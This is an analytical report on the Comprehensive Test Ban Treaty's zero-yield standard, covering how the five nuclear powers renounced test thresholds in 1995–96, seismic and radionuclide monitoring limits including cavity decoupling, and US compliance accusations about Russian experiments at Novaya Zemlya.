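In 1994 the five powers might have got a small allowance if they had agreed on one. Many of the other delegations were willing to tolerate hydronuclear experiments in return for an early treaty, but by the following summer they no longer were. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made that treaty permanent, and the nuclear powers promised "utmost restraint" on testing. China exploded a bomb four days later. In June, President Chirac announced up to eight more French tests, and it became known that the Pentagon was pressing for a limit of 500 tons. States without nuclear weapons felt cheated and opposed any threshold more firmly.

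The difficulty of checking very low yields, which had been a reason for allowing them in 1994, became a reason for banning them in 1995. Opponents argued that inspectors would struggle to tell a permitted hydronuclear experiment from a forbidden test of a small weapon.

France moved first, after consumers in several countries boycotted its wine and protesters besieged its embassies. On 9 August 1995 a Foreign Ministry spokesman was asked on American radio whether France now meant zero, and whether that ruled out hydronuclear tests. He confirmed "zero". The French ambassador endorsed the Australian text in Geneva the next day.

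Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban on 11 August. A report he had just received from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that tests below a kiloton would add little to the safety of the stockpile. In the bargaining among the five, China would not accept 4 pounds as zero and the others wanted much more. That left Clinton to choose between a real zero and a far higher limit, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). He attached six "safeguards", including a readiness to leave the treaty if the government could no longer certify a key weapon without testing.

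Britain followed on 14 September. It had little choice, because it had depended on the American test site since 1962. In April its ambassador, Michael Weston, had backed the Australian text on the understanding that it would not stop Britain from keeping its weapons safe and reliable, which others took as a reference to hydronuclear experiments. In September he gave the same text a different meaning, saying that the treaty should allow no test explosion involving any release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small".

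Russia was angry at the decision and took longer to endorse a zero-yield ban. On 23 October, Clinton announced that he and President Yeltsin both supported a true zero-yield ban, while Yeltsin stood beside him, nodding and smiling. The Acronym Institute at first reported this as an announcement by Yeltsin, but six months later it wrote that Russia had still not endorsed the idea on its own behalf. Yeltsin himself said at a summit in April 1996 that all had agreed to ban "any size of test forever".

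A few weeks earlier, on 28 March 1996, China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, told the Conference that delegations now had a common understanding of "any nuclear weapon test explosion", and that the treaty would ban such explosions "without any threshold". He therefore withdrew the phrase about releasing nuclear energy. China still insisted on allowing peaceful nuclear explosions until that summer, when it accepted a ban on them in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider them by consensus. Grigory Berdennikov formally accepted the Australian text for Russia in Geneva on 14 May.

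| State | Yield it had wanted to allow | Formal commitment to zero | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 100–300 tons | 10 August 1995 | "truly comprehensive prohibition" |
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | 11 August 1995 | "a true zero yield ban" |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kilograms | 14 September 1995 | no release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small" |
| China | None in public; reportedly about 500 tons in private | 28 March 1996 | "without any threshold" |
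| Russia | 10 tons | 14 May 1996 | "without any 'thresholds'" |

### The case that all five agreed on the same line

The State Department set out the American view in fact sheets on the treaty's scope in September 2011. According to one, quoted by the Arms Control Association, all parties understood when the treaty was signed that it was a "zero-yield" treaty. In another, the department collected statements by the five powers and treated phrases such as "no threshold" and "any release of nuclear energy" as expressing the same idea.

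Stephen Ledogar, who had led the American delegation, gave a more specific account when he testified to the Senate under oath on 7 October 1999. He answered "a categorical 'yes'" to the question of whether Russia had agreed that the treaty would ban hydronuclear experiments but allow experiments that do not reach criticality. He said the other nuclear powers had agreed to this too. Ledogar had an interest in defending a treaty he had negotiated, but he had sat in the closed meetings where the five nuclear powers discussed these experiments.

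The bargaining supports him. Russia spent part of 1994 asking for an allowance of 10 tons, which would have been pointless if it thought that experiments that small fell outside the ban. Everyone in those meetings knew that the dispute was about hydronuclear experiments. Russia accepted a ban without thresholds nine months after Clinton announced how the United States interpreted the Australian text. If Berdennikov had meant to keep an exception, he should have said so then.

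Later Russian statements point the same way. In 2017 deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov co-wrote an article saying that the treaty bans nuclear explosions "whatever the yield", but this leaves open what counts as an explosion. President Medvedev said in 2009 that Russia could use only computer simulations to check its deterrent. Taken literally, that would rule out even the subcritical experiments that Russia reportedly conducts, so he was probably not trying to state the treaty's limits precisely. The best evidence is what Russian officials told their parliament before it approved ratification in 2000. According to the Arms Control Association, they made clear that the ban covers hydronuclear experiments, whatever energy these release. Berdennikov repeated this in 2020.

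The record also gives some support to the part of the American standard that treats subcritical experiments as lawful. The US Department of Energy announced in late 1995 that it would begin such experiments with plutonium in Nevada. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan in Geneva early in 1996, but the delegations did not change the text to forbid it. They adopted the treaty knowing that the United States considered these experiments permitted.

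### The case that the missing definition left room

Critics in the 1999 Senate debate cited the missing definition and doubted that Russia had given up hydronuclear experiments. Ten years later, a congressional commission on nuclear strategy split over whether to ratify the treaty. Its Republican appointees complained that there was "no agreed definition" and that the United States would fall behind as a result. All twelve members agreed that Washington should seek a clear understanding of which tests the treaty bans. The Arms Control Association considers this unnecessary because the parties already say they agree.

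But a promise to ban nuclear explosions of any size does not settle whether a hydronuclear experiment is an explosion. The United States had itself used this ambiguity in 1994, when its delegation declared that the agreement "should not be a threshold treaty" while its government counted a yield of 1.8 kilograms as zero.

Berdennikov may have done something similar. In a May 1996 speech, he surprised his colleagues by saying that Russia had "always argued" for a treaty without thresholds. Perhaps he was only saving face. But if he meant it, Russian officials had seen no contradiction between "no thresholds" and their own request for 10 tons. In that case, the phrase alone does not prove that they had abandoned the request.

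A related weakness of the State Department's list is that the phrases it treats as equivalent differ in meaning. A ban on "any release of nuclear energy" is stricter than a ban on self-sustaining chain reactions, because some nuclei also split in subcritical experiments. If read literally, Weston's words of September 1995 would forbid experiments that the United States conducts openly. Indonesia read the ban even more broadly. It withdrew its own proposal in February 1996 on the understanding that the Australian text "will ban all types of nuclear tests", so not everyone who accepted the text understood it as the Americans did.

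On the American reading, criticality alone does not define an explosion either. The Clinton administration's list of permitted activities includes laser fusion and experiments with fast burst reactors, which go supercritical for an instant by design. Since 1975 the United States has argued that laser fusion is not a nuclear explosion, partly because the energy is "non-destructively contained within a suitable vessel". A Russian lawyer could try to apply that argument to a hydronuclear experiment inside a steel chamber, but it would be a stretch because the American statement concerns millimetre-sized pellets heated by lasers or particle beams. In 1995 Russia preferred a treaty text that listed the environments where explosions were forbidden, and opponents at the talks feared that it hid a similar loophole for contained explosions. Russia later accepted the Australian text, which has no such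 list, and this made the containment argument much harder to sustain.

### The diluted joint statement

In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, offered newer evidence of disagreement. He said that China had joined Russia in "watering down the language" of a statement by the five powers that would have affirmed "a uniform understanding of zero-yield testing" (transcript by Heinrichs, *The Arms Control Landscape ft. DIA Lt. Gen. Robert P. Ashley, Jr*). Ashley didn't give the statement's date or the words the two governments had rejected. He may have meant the joint statement of September 2016.

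If Ashley was right, Russia and China passed up an easy chance to remove the doubt. They may have wanted to keep hydronuclear experiments lawful, or they may have disliked accepting an American term for a treaty that the United States had not ratified. The Russian Foreign Ministry's later remark about not following "US standards" fits either explanation. A rejected draft is therefore weaker evidence than Russia's statements to its own parliament, especially since nobody outside the governments has seen the draft.

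Tim Morrison of the US National Security Council undercut Ashley's point on the same day. He explained the charge against Russia by saying that its actions ran contrary to "its own statements regarding the scope of its obligations". On Morrison's account, Russia had publicly accepted the American standard and was now breaking it, whereas Ashley complained that Russia would not affirm it.

### How the law of treaties treats such a record

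The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose rules of interpretation courts apply widely, requires an interpreter to begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Later agreements between the parties about the meaning also count, as does later practice that shows such an agreement. An interpreter may use the negotiating history as a supplementary means to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the text remains ambiguous.

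The ordinary meaning of "explosion" gives the American case only limited support. Evans (2020), in *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT*, starts from dictionary definitions of an explosion as a sudden, violent burst of energy or a violent blowing apart. In a hydronuclear experiment with a yield of a few grams, the chemical explosive does nearly all the blowing apart. Evans concludes that the treaty bans any test of a completed nuclear device that results in an explosive event, however small the yield, and permits tests without a self-sustaining reaction. Hydronuclear experiments don't fit clearly into either category. They briefly involve a self-sustaining reaction, but designers have to alter a weapon drastically to keep the yield so low, so what they set off is arguably not a completed device.

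The treaty's purpose helps a little more. The preamble presents the end of test explosions as a way to constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons, which favours a strict reading if very small tests help designers. But according to the Acronym Institute, Britain, France and the United States weakened this passage by refusing to name such constraints as an aim of the treaty and accepting them only as a consequence. The treaty also allows subcritical experiments and computer simulation, so its purpose cannot be to stop every activity that might improve a weapon.

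That leaves the phrase ambiguous for the smallest yields, and the Vienna Convention allows ambiguous terms to be interpreted using the negotiating history. The history supports the American reading. Four powers asked for permitted yields, the fifth objected, and all five eventually renounced thresholds in public. The convention also lets a term carry a special meaning if the parties intended one. Calling a release of a few grams an "explosion" gives the word a special meaning, so the United States has to establish that the parties intended it. For Russia, it can cite Ledogar's testimony, the statements to the Russian parliament and Berdennikov's own account. For China, it has Sha's speech and Ledogar's word. Together these make a good case that hydronuclear experiments are banned, though an agreed definition would have made it stronger.

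### Breaking the American rule but not one's own

A state could breach the American standard while keeping to its own reading of the treaty. If Russia ran an experiment that went slightly supercritical and released as much energy as 50 kilograms of TNT, the State Department would call it a violation. But a Russian weapon scientist who counted tests as former minister Mikhailov did would say that no test had taken place.

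That would not make the experiment lawful. A treaty has the same meaning for every party, and Article XV of this one forbids reservations to its articles, so Russia could not have joined on its own definition even if it had announced one. The scientist would probably be wrong, given the evidence of the negotiations, but he might be sincere, and an honest misreading calls for a different response from a deliberate breach. It would be harder for the Russian government to claim such a mistake, because its own diplomats have said that the treaty bans hydronuclear experiments.

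While the treaty is not in force, signatories owe only the looser duty not to defeat its object and purpose. It is doubtful whether one experiment with a yield of a few grams would breach that duty, even if it would break Article I once the treaty applied. A long programme of such experiments would be harder to excuse, particularly if it helped develop new weapons.

None of this helps China much, because the alleged explosion at Lop Nur would have been far larger than a hydronuclear experiment. China reportedly once wanted the treaty to allow yields of several hundred tons, but even then it never claimed that a blast of that size was not an explosion.

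## How small a nuclear explosion monitoring can detect

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the designers of its International Monitoring System (IMS) aimed to detect those of at least 1 kiloton, according to *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* (Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020). In 1993, before energy secretary Hazel O'Leary argued for zero, American agencies had favoured 1 kiloton as the treaty's limit because they were confident they could verify it.

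The network now does better than that in much of the world, and at some old test sites it can detect explosions of a few tons. What it can detect depends heavily on where an explosion takes place and whether anyone has tried to muffle it.

### Detecting, locating and identifying an event

Monitoring involves three tasks: detecting that something shook the ground, locating where it happened, and identifying whether it was an explosion, an earthquake or something else. The CTBTO handles detection and location. It also filters out events that clearly resemble earthquakes, but the treaty leaves identification to the member states, as the National Research Council explains. Even with better data on the alleged Chinese test of 2020, the organisation would have left governments to judge whether it was a nuclear test.

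The network detects underground explosions mainly with 50 primary seismic stations, which send data to Vienna continuously. Once these detect something, 120 auxiliary stations supply extra data. Software logs the arrival of a signal when the average ground motion over a short window jumps relative to the average over a longer one. Many primary stations are arrays, groups of sensors that together pick out weak signals better than one sensor can. The gain is at most the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 is up to four times as sensitive as one, according to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

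One arrival at one station is weak evidence, because many local disturbances can trigger the software. Analysts look for a single place and time of origin that would explain the arrivals at several stations. The CTBTO includes an event in its main catalogue, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, only if at least three primary stations recorded it. Péczeli and Goodwin say that detection at three well-placed stations gives 95 per cent confidence.

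Each extra station makes a coincidental match much less likely, according to a calculation in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017). If a station logs a false arrival every ten minutes on average, the chance that one falls within a second of the time predicted for a particular event is about 1 in 300. The chance of this happening at four stations for the same event is roughly 1 in ten billion.

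The rule also keeps some real events out of the catalogue, so the absence of an entry does not show that nothing happened. Kitov and Rozhkov describe three small aftershocks of North Korean nuclear tests that CTBTO analysts confirmed but left out of the bulletin because only two primary stations had recorded each of them.

### Explosions and earthquakes

Analysts compare two kinds of seismic wave to help tell an explosion from an earthquake. Compressional waves push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, while shear waves move it from side to side. An explosion presses outward on the rock all around it, so it produces mostly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger shear waves. A high ratio of compressional to shear waves therefore suggests an explosion.

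For larger events, seismologists can make a similar comparison thousands of kilometres away. Small events are measurable only at closer stations, where irregularities in the Earth's crust distort the waves. At these stations, the ratio works best at high frequencies. Kitov and Rozhkov compared North Korea's six nuclear tests with six aftershocks of those tests and found that the two groups separated cleanly. At one array, they put the chance that any given aftershock belonged with the explosions at less than 0.004 per cent. They caution that the result may not apply to natural earthquakes in the area, because they compared the explosions only with aftershocks.

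The method is less reliable when few stations record an event. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, warned in February 2026 that natural earthquakes can also show strong compressional waves, particularly when only one good station has recorded them (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

The ratio also cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2020) point out in *Colloquium* that if no radioactive gas escapes, a government could in theory claim that a small nuclear test was a chemical blast. It could not easily pass the test off as ordinary mining, because miners usually fire many charges in quick succession, which leaves a different seismic trace from a single explosion.

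### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its magnitude, using the formula

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each extra unit means waves ten times as large. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, and b is how much magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Researchers find both constants by plotting past tests of known yield. For explosions in close contact with hard, stable rock, such as the rock under the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, they commonly use a = 4.45 and b = 0.75.

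The CTBTO's Robert Floyd said in February 2026 that the IMS can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more. An explosion of that size has a seismic magnitude of about 4.2, according to the formula 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons.

The constants vary with the geology. The National Academies cite almost the same values for Kazakhstan, 4.45 and 0.77, but 3.87 and 0.86 for the American test site in Nevada, where the ground weakens seismic waves more. A 500-ton explosion there would produce a magnitude of only about 3.6, and reaching 4.2 would take roughly 2.5 kilotons.

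Extending the formula to very small explosions introduces another uncertainty. The National Research Council's figures imply a value of b close to 1, meaning that the size of the waves is nearly proportional to the yield. The choice of b makes almost no difference at 500 tons, but the council's figure of 22 tons for a magnitude of 2.8 falls to about 6 tons if b is 0.75. Yield estimates for explosions of a few tens of tons can therefore differ severalfold for the same magnitude.

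The next table lists the main published figures for what the IMS can detect, with the magnitude each value of b gives for an explosion in hard rock. The calculation uses 3 tons for "a few tons".

| Yield | Where it applies | Magnitude if b = 0.75 | Magnitude if b = 1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | Design goal for the whole network | 4.5 | 4.5 | Péczeli and Goodwin |
| 500 tons | Capability stated by Floyd | 4.2 | 4.1 | Liang |
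| 90 tons | Parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.7 | 3.4 | Péczeli and Goodwin |
| 15 tons | Novaya Zemlya | 3.1 | 2.6 | National Research Council |
| A few tons | Test sites with records of earlier explosions | 2.6 | 1.9 | Péczeli and Goodwin |

These figures are compatible. Floyd's is presumably a yield that the network can detect almost anywhere, while the lower ones apply where rock carries seismic waves well or where the analysts know the site. None of them is a sharp limit. For example, the network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion, so it would detect some smaller ones and miss some larger ones.

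The CTBTO's catalogue of seismic events can be used to check Floyd's figure. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular proportion, so a shortfall of small events suggests that the network is missing some. Kitov examined more than 5,000 events catalogued since 2003 in a broad area that includes Lop Nur. He found the catalogue roughly complete down to magnitude 4.0, with a growing shortfall below that. In hard rock, magnitude 4.0 corresponds to an explosion of about 250 to 350 tons, reasonably close to Floyd's figure.

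The United States can detect more than these figures suggest because it has its own stations and satellites as well as the CTBTO's data. The National Research Council rates the American system as better than the IMS, but gives the details only in a classified version of its study. Outsiders therefore do not know how small a test the United States can detect.

### Matching a signal against stored waveforms

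Analysts can lower the detection threshold by looking for signals that resemble recordings of earlier events. Waves from two events at almost the same place travel through the same rock to a station, so they arrive with much the same pattern of wiggles even if one event was far weaker. Software compares the recording of a known event with successive stretches of the station's continuous data and calculates how closely each one matches. A sharp peak in the match can reveal a weak signal that ordinary software would overlook.

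According to Kitov, this technique lowers the threshold by about a factor of ten. In computer-generated noise, it can detect an exact copy of the template that is only about a tenth as strong as the noise. Real noise is less random, and the technique works less well in areas with many earthquakes, whose signals resemble one another.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a suitable earlier event. For nearby stations, the new event has to be within several kilometres of the earlier one. The type of event also matters. Kitov and Rozhkov found several of the North Korean aftershocks by using the nuclear tests as templates, but found the sixth only by using other aftershocks. This suggests that a small explosion in a cavity might match the records of earlier, unmuffled tests less well than another unmuffled test would.

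Waveform matching works best at the old test sites, where stations have recorded many explosions. Péczeli and Goodwin conclude that even a muffled test of a few hundred tons at a known site should be detectable. That estimate doesn't apply to a new site without such records.

### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

In an ordinary underground test, the device is in close contact with the rock. Much of the energy melts and deforms the rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. If the cavity is big enough, its walls flex and spring back without permanent damage, and the waves that travel outward are much weaker. The decoupling factor is how many times weaker they are. Making the cavity even larger doesn't weaken the waves further, so a test always produces some seismic signal.

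The National Research Council lists only three known nuclear explosions that provide evidence about decoupling. The best result came from Sterling, a 380-ton American test conducted in 1966 in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity created by an earlier nuclear explosion. Sterling's seismic waves were about 72 times weaker than those of an ordinary explosion of the same yield, and commentators have used 70 as a rule of thumb ever since.

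The Soviet Union tried a much larger explosion in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, setting off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity left by a 64-kiloton explosion five years earlier. The 64-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 explosion 4.06, which means the seismic waves were 100 times weaker in 1976. The lower yield explains a factor of about 6 to 8. The cavity accounts for the remaining factor of 12 to 15, but the explosion was too large for it to muffle fully.

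The National Research Council reports that stations as far away as Canada recorded the Azgir test, while Kitov writes that the cavity hid it from stations outside the Soviet Union. The Council's account is more convincing because it cites these recordings and gives a measured magnitude. News reports at the time also identified the event as a decoupled nuclear test.

Theorists have repeatedly predicted stronger decoupling than experiments produced. In 1960, researchers at the RAND Corporation suggested that a cavity could reduce an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 300. A calculation made just before Sterling predicted a factor of about 125. Later computer models, adjusted to fit Sterling's result, still gave 50 to 65 for Azgir. A government planning a secret test would have good reason to distrust such predictions, since it would learn the true factor only after the explosion.

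Salt is the best-studied material, but neither Novaya Zemlya nor Lop Nur has salt deposits thick enough for such a test. Liang reports that the National Academies expect a decoupling factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. No nuclear test has confirmed that estimate, because the third known test, the American Mill Yard explosion of 1985, took place in soft rock and had an uncertain decoupling factor. Kitov reports that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities have achieved factors of about 5 to 10.

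| Setting | Decoupling factor | Apparent size of a 1-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Salt, fully decoupled (Sterling) | About 72 | About 14 tons |
| Hard rock (estimate) | 20–40 | 25–50 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity (chemical explosions) | 5–10 | 100–200 tons |

In every row, a muffled 1-kiloton explosion would look smaller than Floyd's 500 tons, so the network could miss it in a poorly covered region. At a test site where the network can detect a few tons, the network would detect the explosion in all three settings.

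Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. For a fully decoupled 1-kiloton explosion, the cavity reduces the seismic signal by a factor of 70 at low frequencies, but by only about 30 at 15 vibrations per second and about 10 at 25. High-frequency waves fade with distance, but modern stations within a few hundred kilometres can often record them. More stations near a suspected site would therefore offset part of this reduction.

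The larger the yield, the harder it is to build a suitable cavity and hide the work. The National Research Council's seismologists judged that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly conceal tests of 1 to 10 kilotons by reducing the seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 100. In its main report, the Council considered evasion credible for yields below a few kilotons worldwide, but only up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored places. It considered Russia and China the countries most capable of such evasion.

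### Radioactive gas

Muffling an explosion's seismic waves does not contain its radioactivity. Fission produces radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that does not react with rock and can seep through cracks to the surface. Half of the monitoring network's 80 planned radioactivity stations will be able to measure xenon. A clear detection would show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot do.

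Kitov argues that leaking gas would easily expose a muffled test in hard rock. Thick salt seals better, but the two test sites now under suspicion do not have it. An explosion that stays contained at first can also leak later, as happened when workers ventilated the Mill Yard tunnel and released radioactive material into the atmosphere.

Péczeli and Goodwin are less optimistic, saying that even new nuclear states are getting better at containing their tests, and that reactors and medical isotope factories release the same kinds of xenon as nuclear tests. When a station picks up xenon from several sources, analysts struggle to tell how much came from a suspected test. A leak could therefore expose a secret test, but finding no xenon is poor evidence that there was no test.

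### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

The United States is now trying to measure decoupling more precisely. On 30 September 2026 the Energy Department's NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment focused on detecting decoupled explosions, the type the United States alleges China carried out in 2020. Researchers measured ground motion, low-pitched sound and electromagnetic signals. They also sampled the air for chemical traces and for radioactive tracers used in the experiment.

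This was probably the second explosion in a planned series of three. *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to explode the same type and weight of charge under three conditions: in close contact with the rock, fully decoupled and partly decoupled. The fully decoupled explosion was scheduled for 2026 and the partly decoupled one for 2027, in the tunnel that the NNSA used in September.

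The series began on 18 October 2023 with the explosion in close contact with the rock. It was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). Stations at least 300 kilometres away recorded it. Because the charge and the site stay the same, researchers can attribute most of the difference between the signals to the cavity. They can also compare how gas moves through rock that the explosions have damaged to different degrees.

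By early December 2026 the NNSA had published no results from the September experiment, and its announcement did not give the size of the charge. The tunnel runs through layers of volcanic ash, so a factor measured there won't apply directly to granite, although it should help researchers test the models they use for other sites.

### Why hydronuclear experiments are different

Better stations and software can keep lowering the detection threshold for ordinary nuclear tests, but they cannot make hydronuclear experiments detectable. According to Péczeli and Goodwin, the yields of these experiments are more than 100,000 times smaller than what the IMS was built to detect. The chemical explosive also usually releases much more energy than the nuclear reaction.

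Two hypothetical experiments each use 50 kilograms of chemical explosive and some plutonium. The chain reaction dies out in the permitted experiment, but in the forbidden one it briefly grows and releases nuclear energy equal to 5 grams of TNT. This adds one part in ten thousand to the energy of the explosion and changes its magnitude by less than 0.0001, far less than the ordinary variation between two charges. A distant seismometer could not distinguish the two experiments.

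The difficulty remains even when the nuclear yield is larger than the chemical one. If the nuclear reaction released as much energy as 100 kilograms of TNT, a station close enough to detect the tremor would record only the combined effect of the nuclear and chemical energy. An analyst who didn't know how much chemical explosive was used could not tell whether any of the energy was nuclear.

The chain reaction leaves other evidence, but little of it would reach a distant observer. Rock around an underground experiment stops the neutrons, and a strong metal vessel can contain the radioactive debris and gas. Neutrinos, particles that radioactive fragments emit as they decay, pass through rock but are extremely hard to detect. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that the largest proposed detector, with about 200,000 cubic metres of water, could detect a 1-kiloton explosion from only about 20 kilometres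 away. That distance scales with the square root of the yield, so for a 1-kilogram explosion, a million times smaller, it would be about 20 metres.

Péczeli and Goodwin conclude that the best way to verify zero yield is to have "someone in the room", which would require access that governments now refuse. Spies and informants might also reveal what happened, but Péczeli and Goodwin consider them less dependable than seismic stations because the country relying on them does not fully control them.

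This limit may also have influenced what some weapon scientists thought they were allowed to do. George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Péczeli and Goodwin that Russian laboratory experts had said in the 1990s that anything "undetectable" was allowed. If those experts meant it literally, they would have considered a well-contained hydronuclear experiment permissible, whatever their diplomats had agreed in Geneva.

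## The evidence on Russia's activity at Novaya Zemlya

Distant instruments cannot distinguish a slightly supercritical experiment from a permitted one, so the American charge against Russia rests on classified intelligence. Outsiders have to work from officials' public statements of their conclusions, some remarks by Russian weapon scientists, satellite pictures of the test site, and the absence of any reported detection by the monitoring network. The officials have changed their wording several times since 2019, in some cases going from saying that Russia could conduct forbidden experiments to saying that it has.

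### From "probably" to "has conducted"

On 29 May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said in a speech that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. In American intelligence reports, "probably" usually means a chance of about 55 to 80 per cent, though Ashley may not have meant it so exactly. His statement did not refer to any particular test. He also said that Russia's approach to testing had helped it develop new warheads, which implies that some kind of testing had taken place.

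Ashley said less when questioned. According to Heinrichs's *Transcript* of the event, he first explained that the Russians had set up their facilities so that they could go beyond zero yield. Michael Gordon of the Wall Street Journal asked whether they were actually doing so, and Ashley replied that he believed "they have the capability to do that". Gordon then asked whether the activities involved the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT or something larger, and Ashley said he could not quantify it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association asked whether Russia had violated the treaty or only had facilities that could. Ashley instead answered another part of Kimball's question, about whether Russia accepted the American definition.

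The claim that Russia has the capability is weak, because any laboratory equipped for subcritical experiments has much the same capability. Ashley may have said as much as he could in public. Later that day Tim Morrison of the National Security Council returned to the stronger claim, saying that Russia had "taken actions" contrary to its own account of its obligations.

Two weeks later, on 13 June, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) dropped the word "probably". Its *DIA Statement on Lt. Gen. Ashley's Remarks at Hudson Institute* (2019) says the US government as a whole has assessed that Russia "has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield". The statement gives no dates, number of tests or yields. Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance*, pointed out that the agency also did not state its level of confidence or explain whether it had new intelligence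 or had reinterpreted old intelligence.

The agency presumably used "nuclear yield" to mean a self-sustaining reaction, though the words could also cover the trace of energy from a subcritical experiment. It called Russia's actions inconsistent with commitments that the United States, Britain and France had made, but did not say that Russia had made the same commitment.

The statement is hard to reconcile with what an earlier administration told Congress. In December 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, then the under secretary of state for arms control, testified that only North Korea had conducted nuclear weapons tests that produced a nuclear yield this century. She and the DIA could both be right if the Russian tests took place before 2001 or after her testimony, or if she did not count a hydronuclear experiment as a weapons test. Otherwise, the agencies had changed their assessment of the years from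 2001 to 2015. The government has never publicly explained the difference.

### The finding in the compliance reports

The State Department's compliance report covers the previous calendar year, but its finding on Russia mostly concerns earlier activity. Kimball noted that the version the department released in April 2019 did not charge Russia with violating the test ban. The charge appeared in a fuller version that August. According to the Arms Control Association, the department wrote that Russia "probably conducted" weapons-related tests at Novaya Zemlya at some time between 1995 and 2018. That period begins a year before Russia signed the treaty, so a test in 1995 would not have violated it.

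In 2020 the department dropped "probably" and said that Russia had conducted experiments that created nuclear yield. But it added that it did not know "how many, if any," supercritical experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. The Arms Control Association read this as an apparent retreat, though it applied only to 2019, and the department had become more confident about earlier years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* objected that the department offered little evidence for its charges.

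| Report | Year covered | What the State Department concluded about Russia |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 2018 | "Probably conducted" weapons-related tests between 1995 and 2018 |
| 2020 | 2019 | Had created nuclear yield in the past; unknown whether it held any supercritical experiments in 2019 |
| 2021 | 2020 | Past experiments were inconsistent with the American zero-yield standard; concerns for 2020 suspended |
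| 2022 | 2021 | Some activities since 1996 had failed to meet the standard; concerns remained |
| 2023 | 2022 | Concerns remained |
| 2024 | 2023 | Concerns remained, because of Russian secrecy and the earlier findings |
| 2025 | 2024 | No new developments; earlier findings described as "supercritical nuclear weapons tests" |

The Biden administration published the 2021 report and kept the charge. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reported that the administration suspended its concerns about 2020 because the pandemic might have curtailed Russia's activities. This uncertainty suggests that American agencies could not reliably detect each forbidden experiment, or they would have known whether Russia had held any that year. They were probably judging partly from how busy the test site was, which cannot show whether a reaction went supercritical.

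Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes the 2022 report, in which the department wrote that Russia's experiments had improved its weapons "regardless of whether" the experiments were consistent with zero yield. The department therefore accepted that permitted experiments could have produced some of the same benefits. Ashley had mentioned better Russian warheads and forbidden testing in the same passage, but the better warheads are weak evidence of forbidden testing if permitted experiments also helped.

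The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) cites earlier assessments that Russia had conducted supercritical tests since renewing its moratorium in 1996. The term "supercritical" removes the ambiguity of "nuclear yield". The department says that it has nothing new to report for 2024. It still has "concerns", a word it uses only when factual or legal uncertainty has kept it from reaching a determination.

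The department bases the charge on two commitments, Russia's moratorium, which is a political promise, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty between Washington and Moscow, in force since 1990. The treaty limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons and requires each side to notify the other of planned tests. A test of a few kilograms is far below the limit, but the department argues that Russia should have given notice of it. Unlike the CTBT, this treaty's protocol defines an explosion, as the release of nuclear energy from an "explosive canister", meaning the casing around the device. The same phrase appears in the 2020 report's statement that Russia "may be testing" in a way that releases nuclear energy from the canister.

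The State Department does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of its annual report by early December. When the accusations against China became public in February, TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* described the April 2025 report as the most recent. Thomas DiNanno relied on the older findings in his Geneva speech that month. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, quoted him as saying that the annual report had "previously assessed" that Russia conducted supercritical tests.

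The only public claim that the Russian tests are recent came from outside the reports. In November 2025, shortly after President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate's intelligence committee, relayed what he had learned from the director of the CIA. He said the agency assessed that Russia and China had both conducted supercritical tests, and that these were "not historic". The statement, which Schneider quotes in full, gives no dates. It does not strictly contradict the 2025 report, because the department may have put recent findings in a classified annex, or the tests may have taken place outside 2024. But the claim reached the public secondhand, from a politician defending the president's decision.

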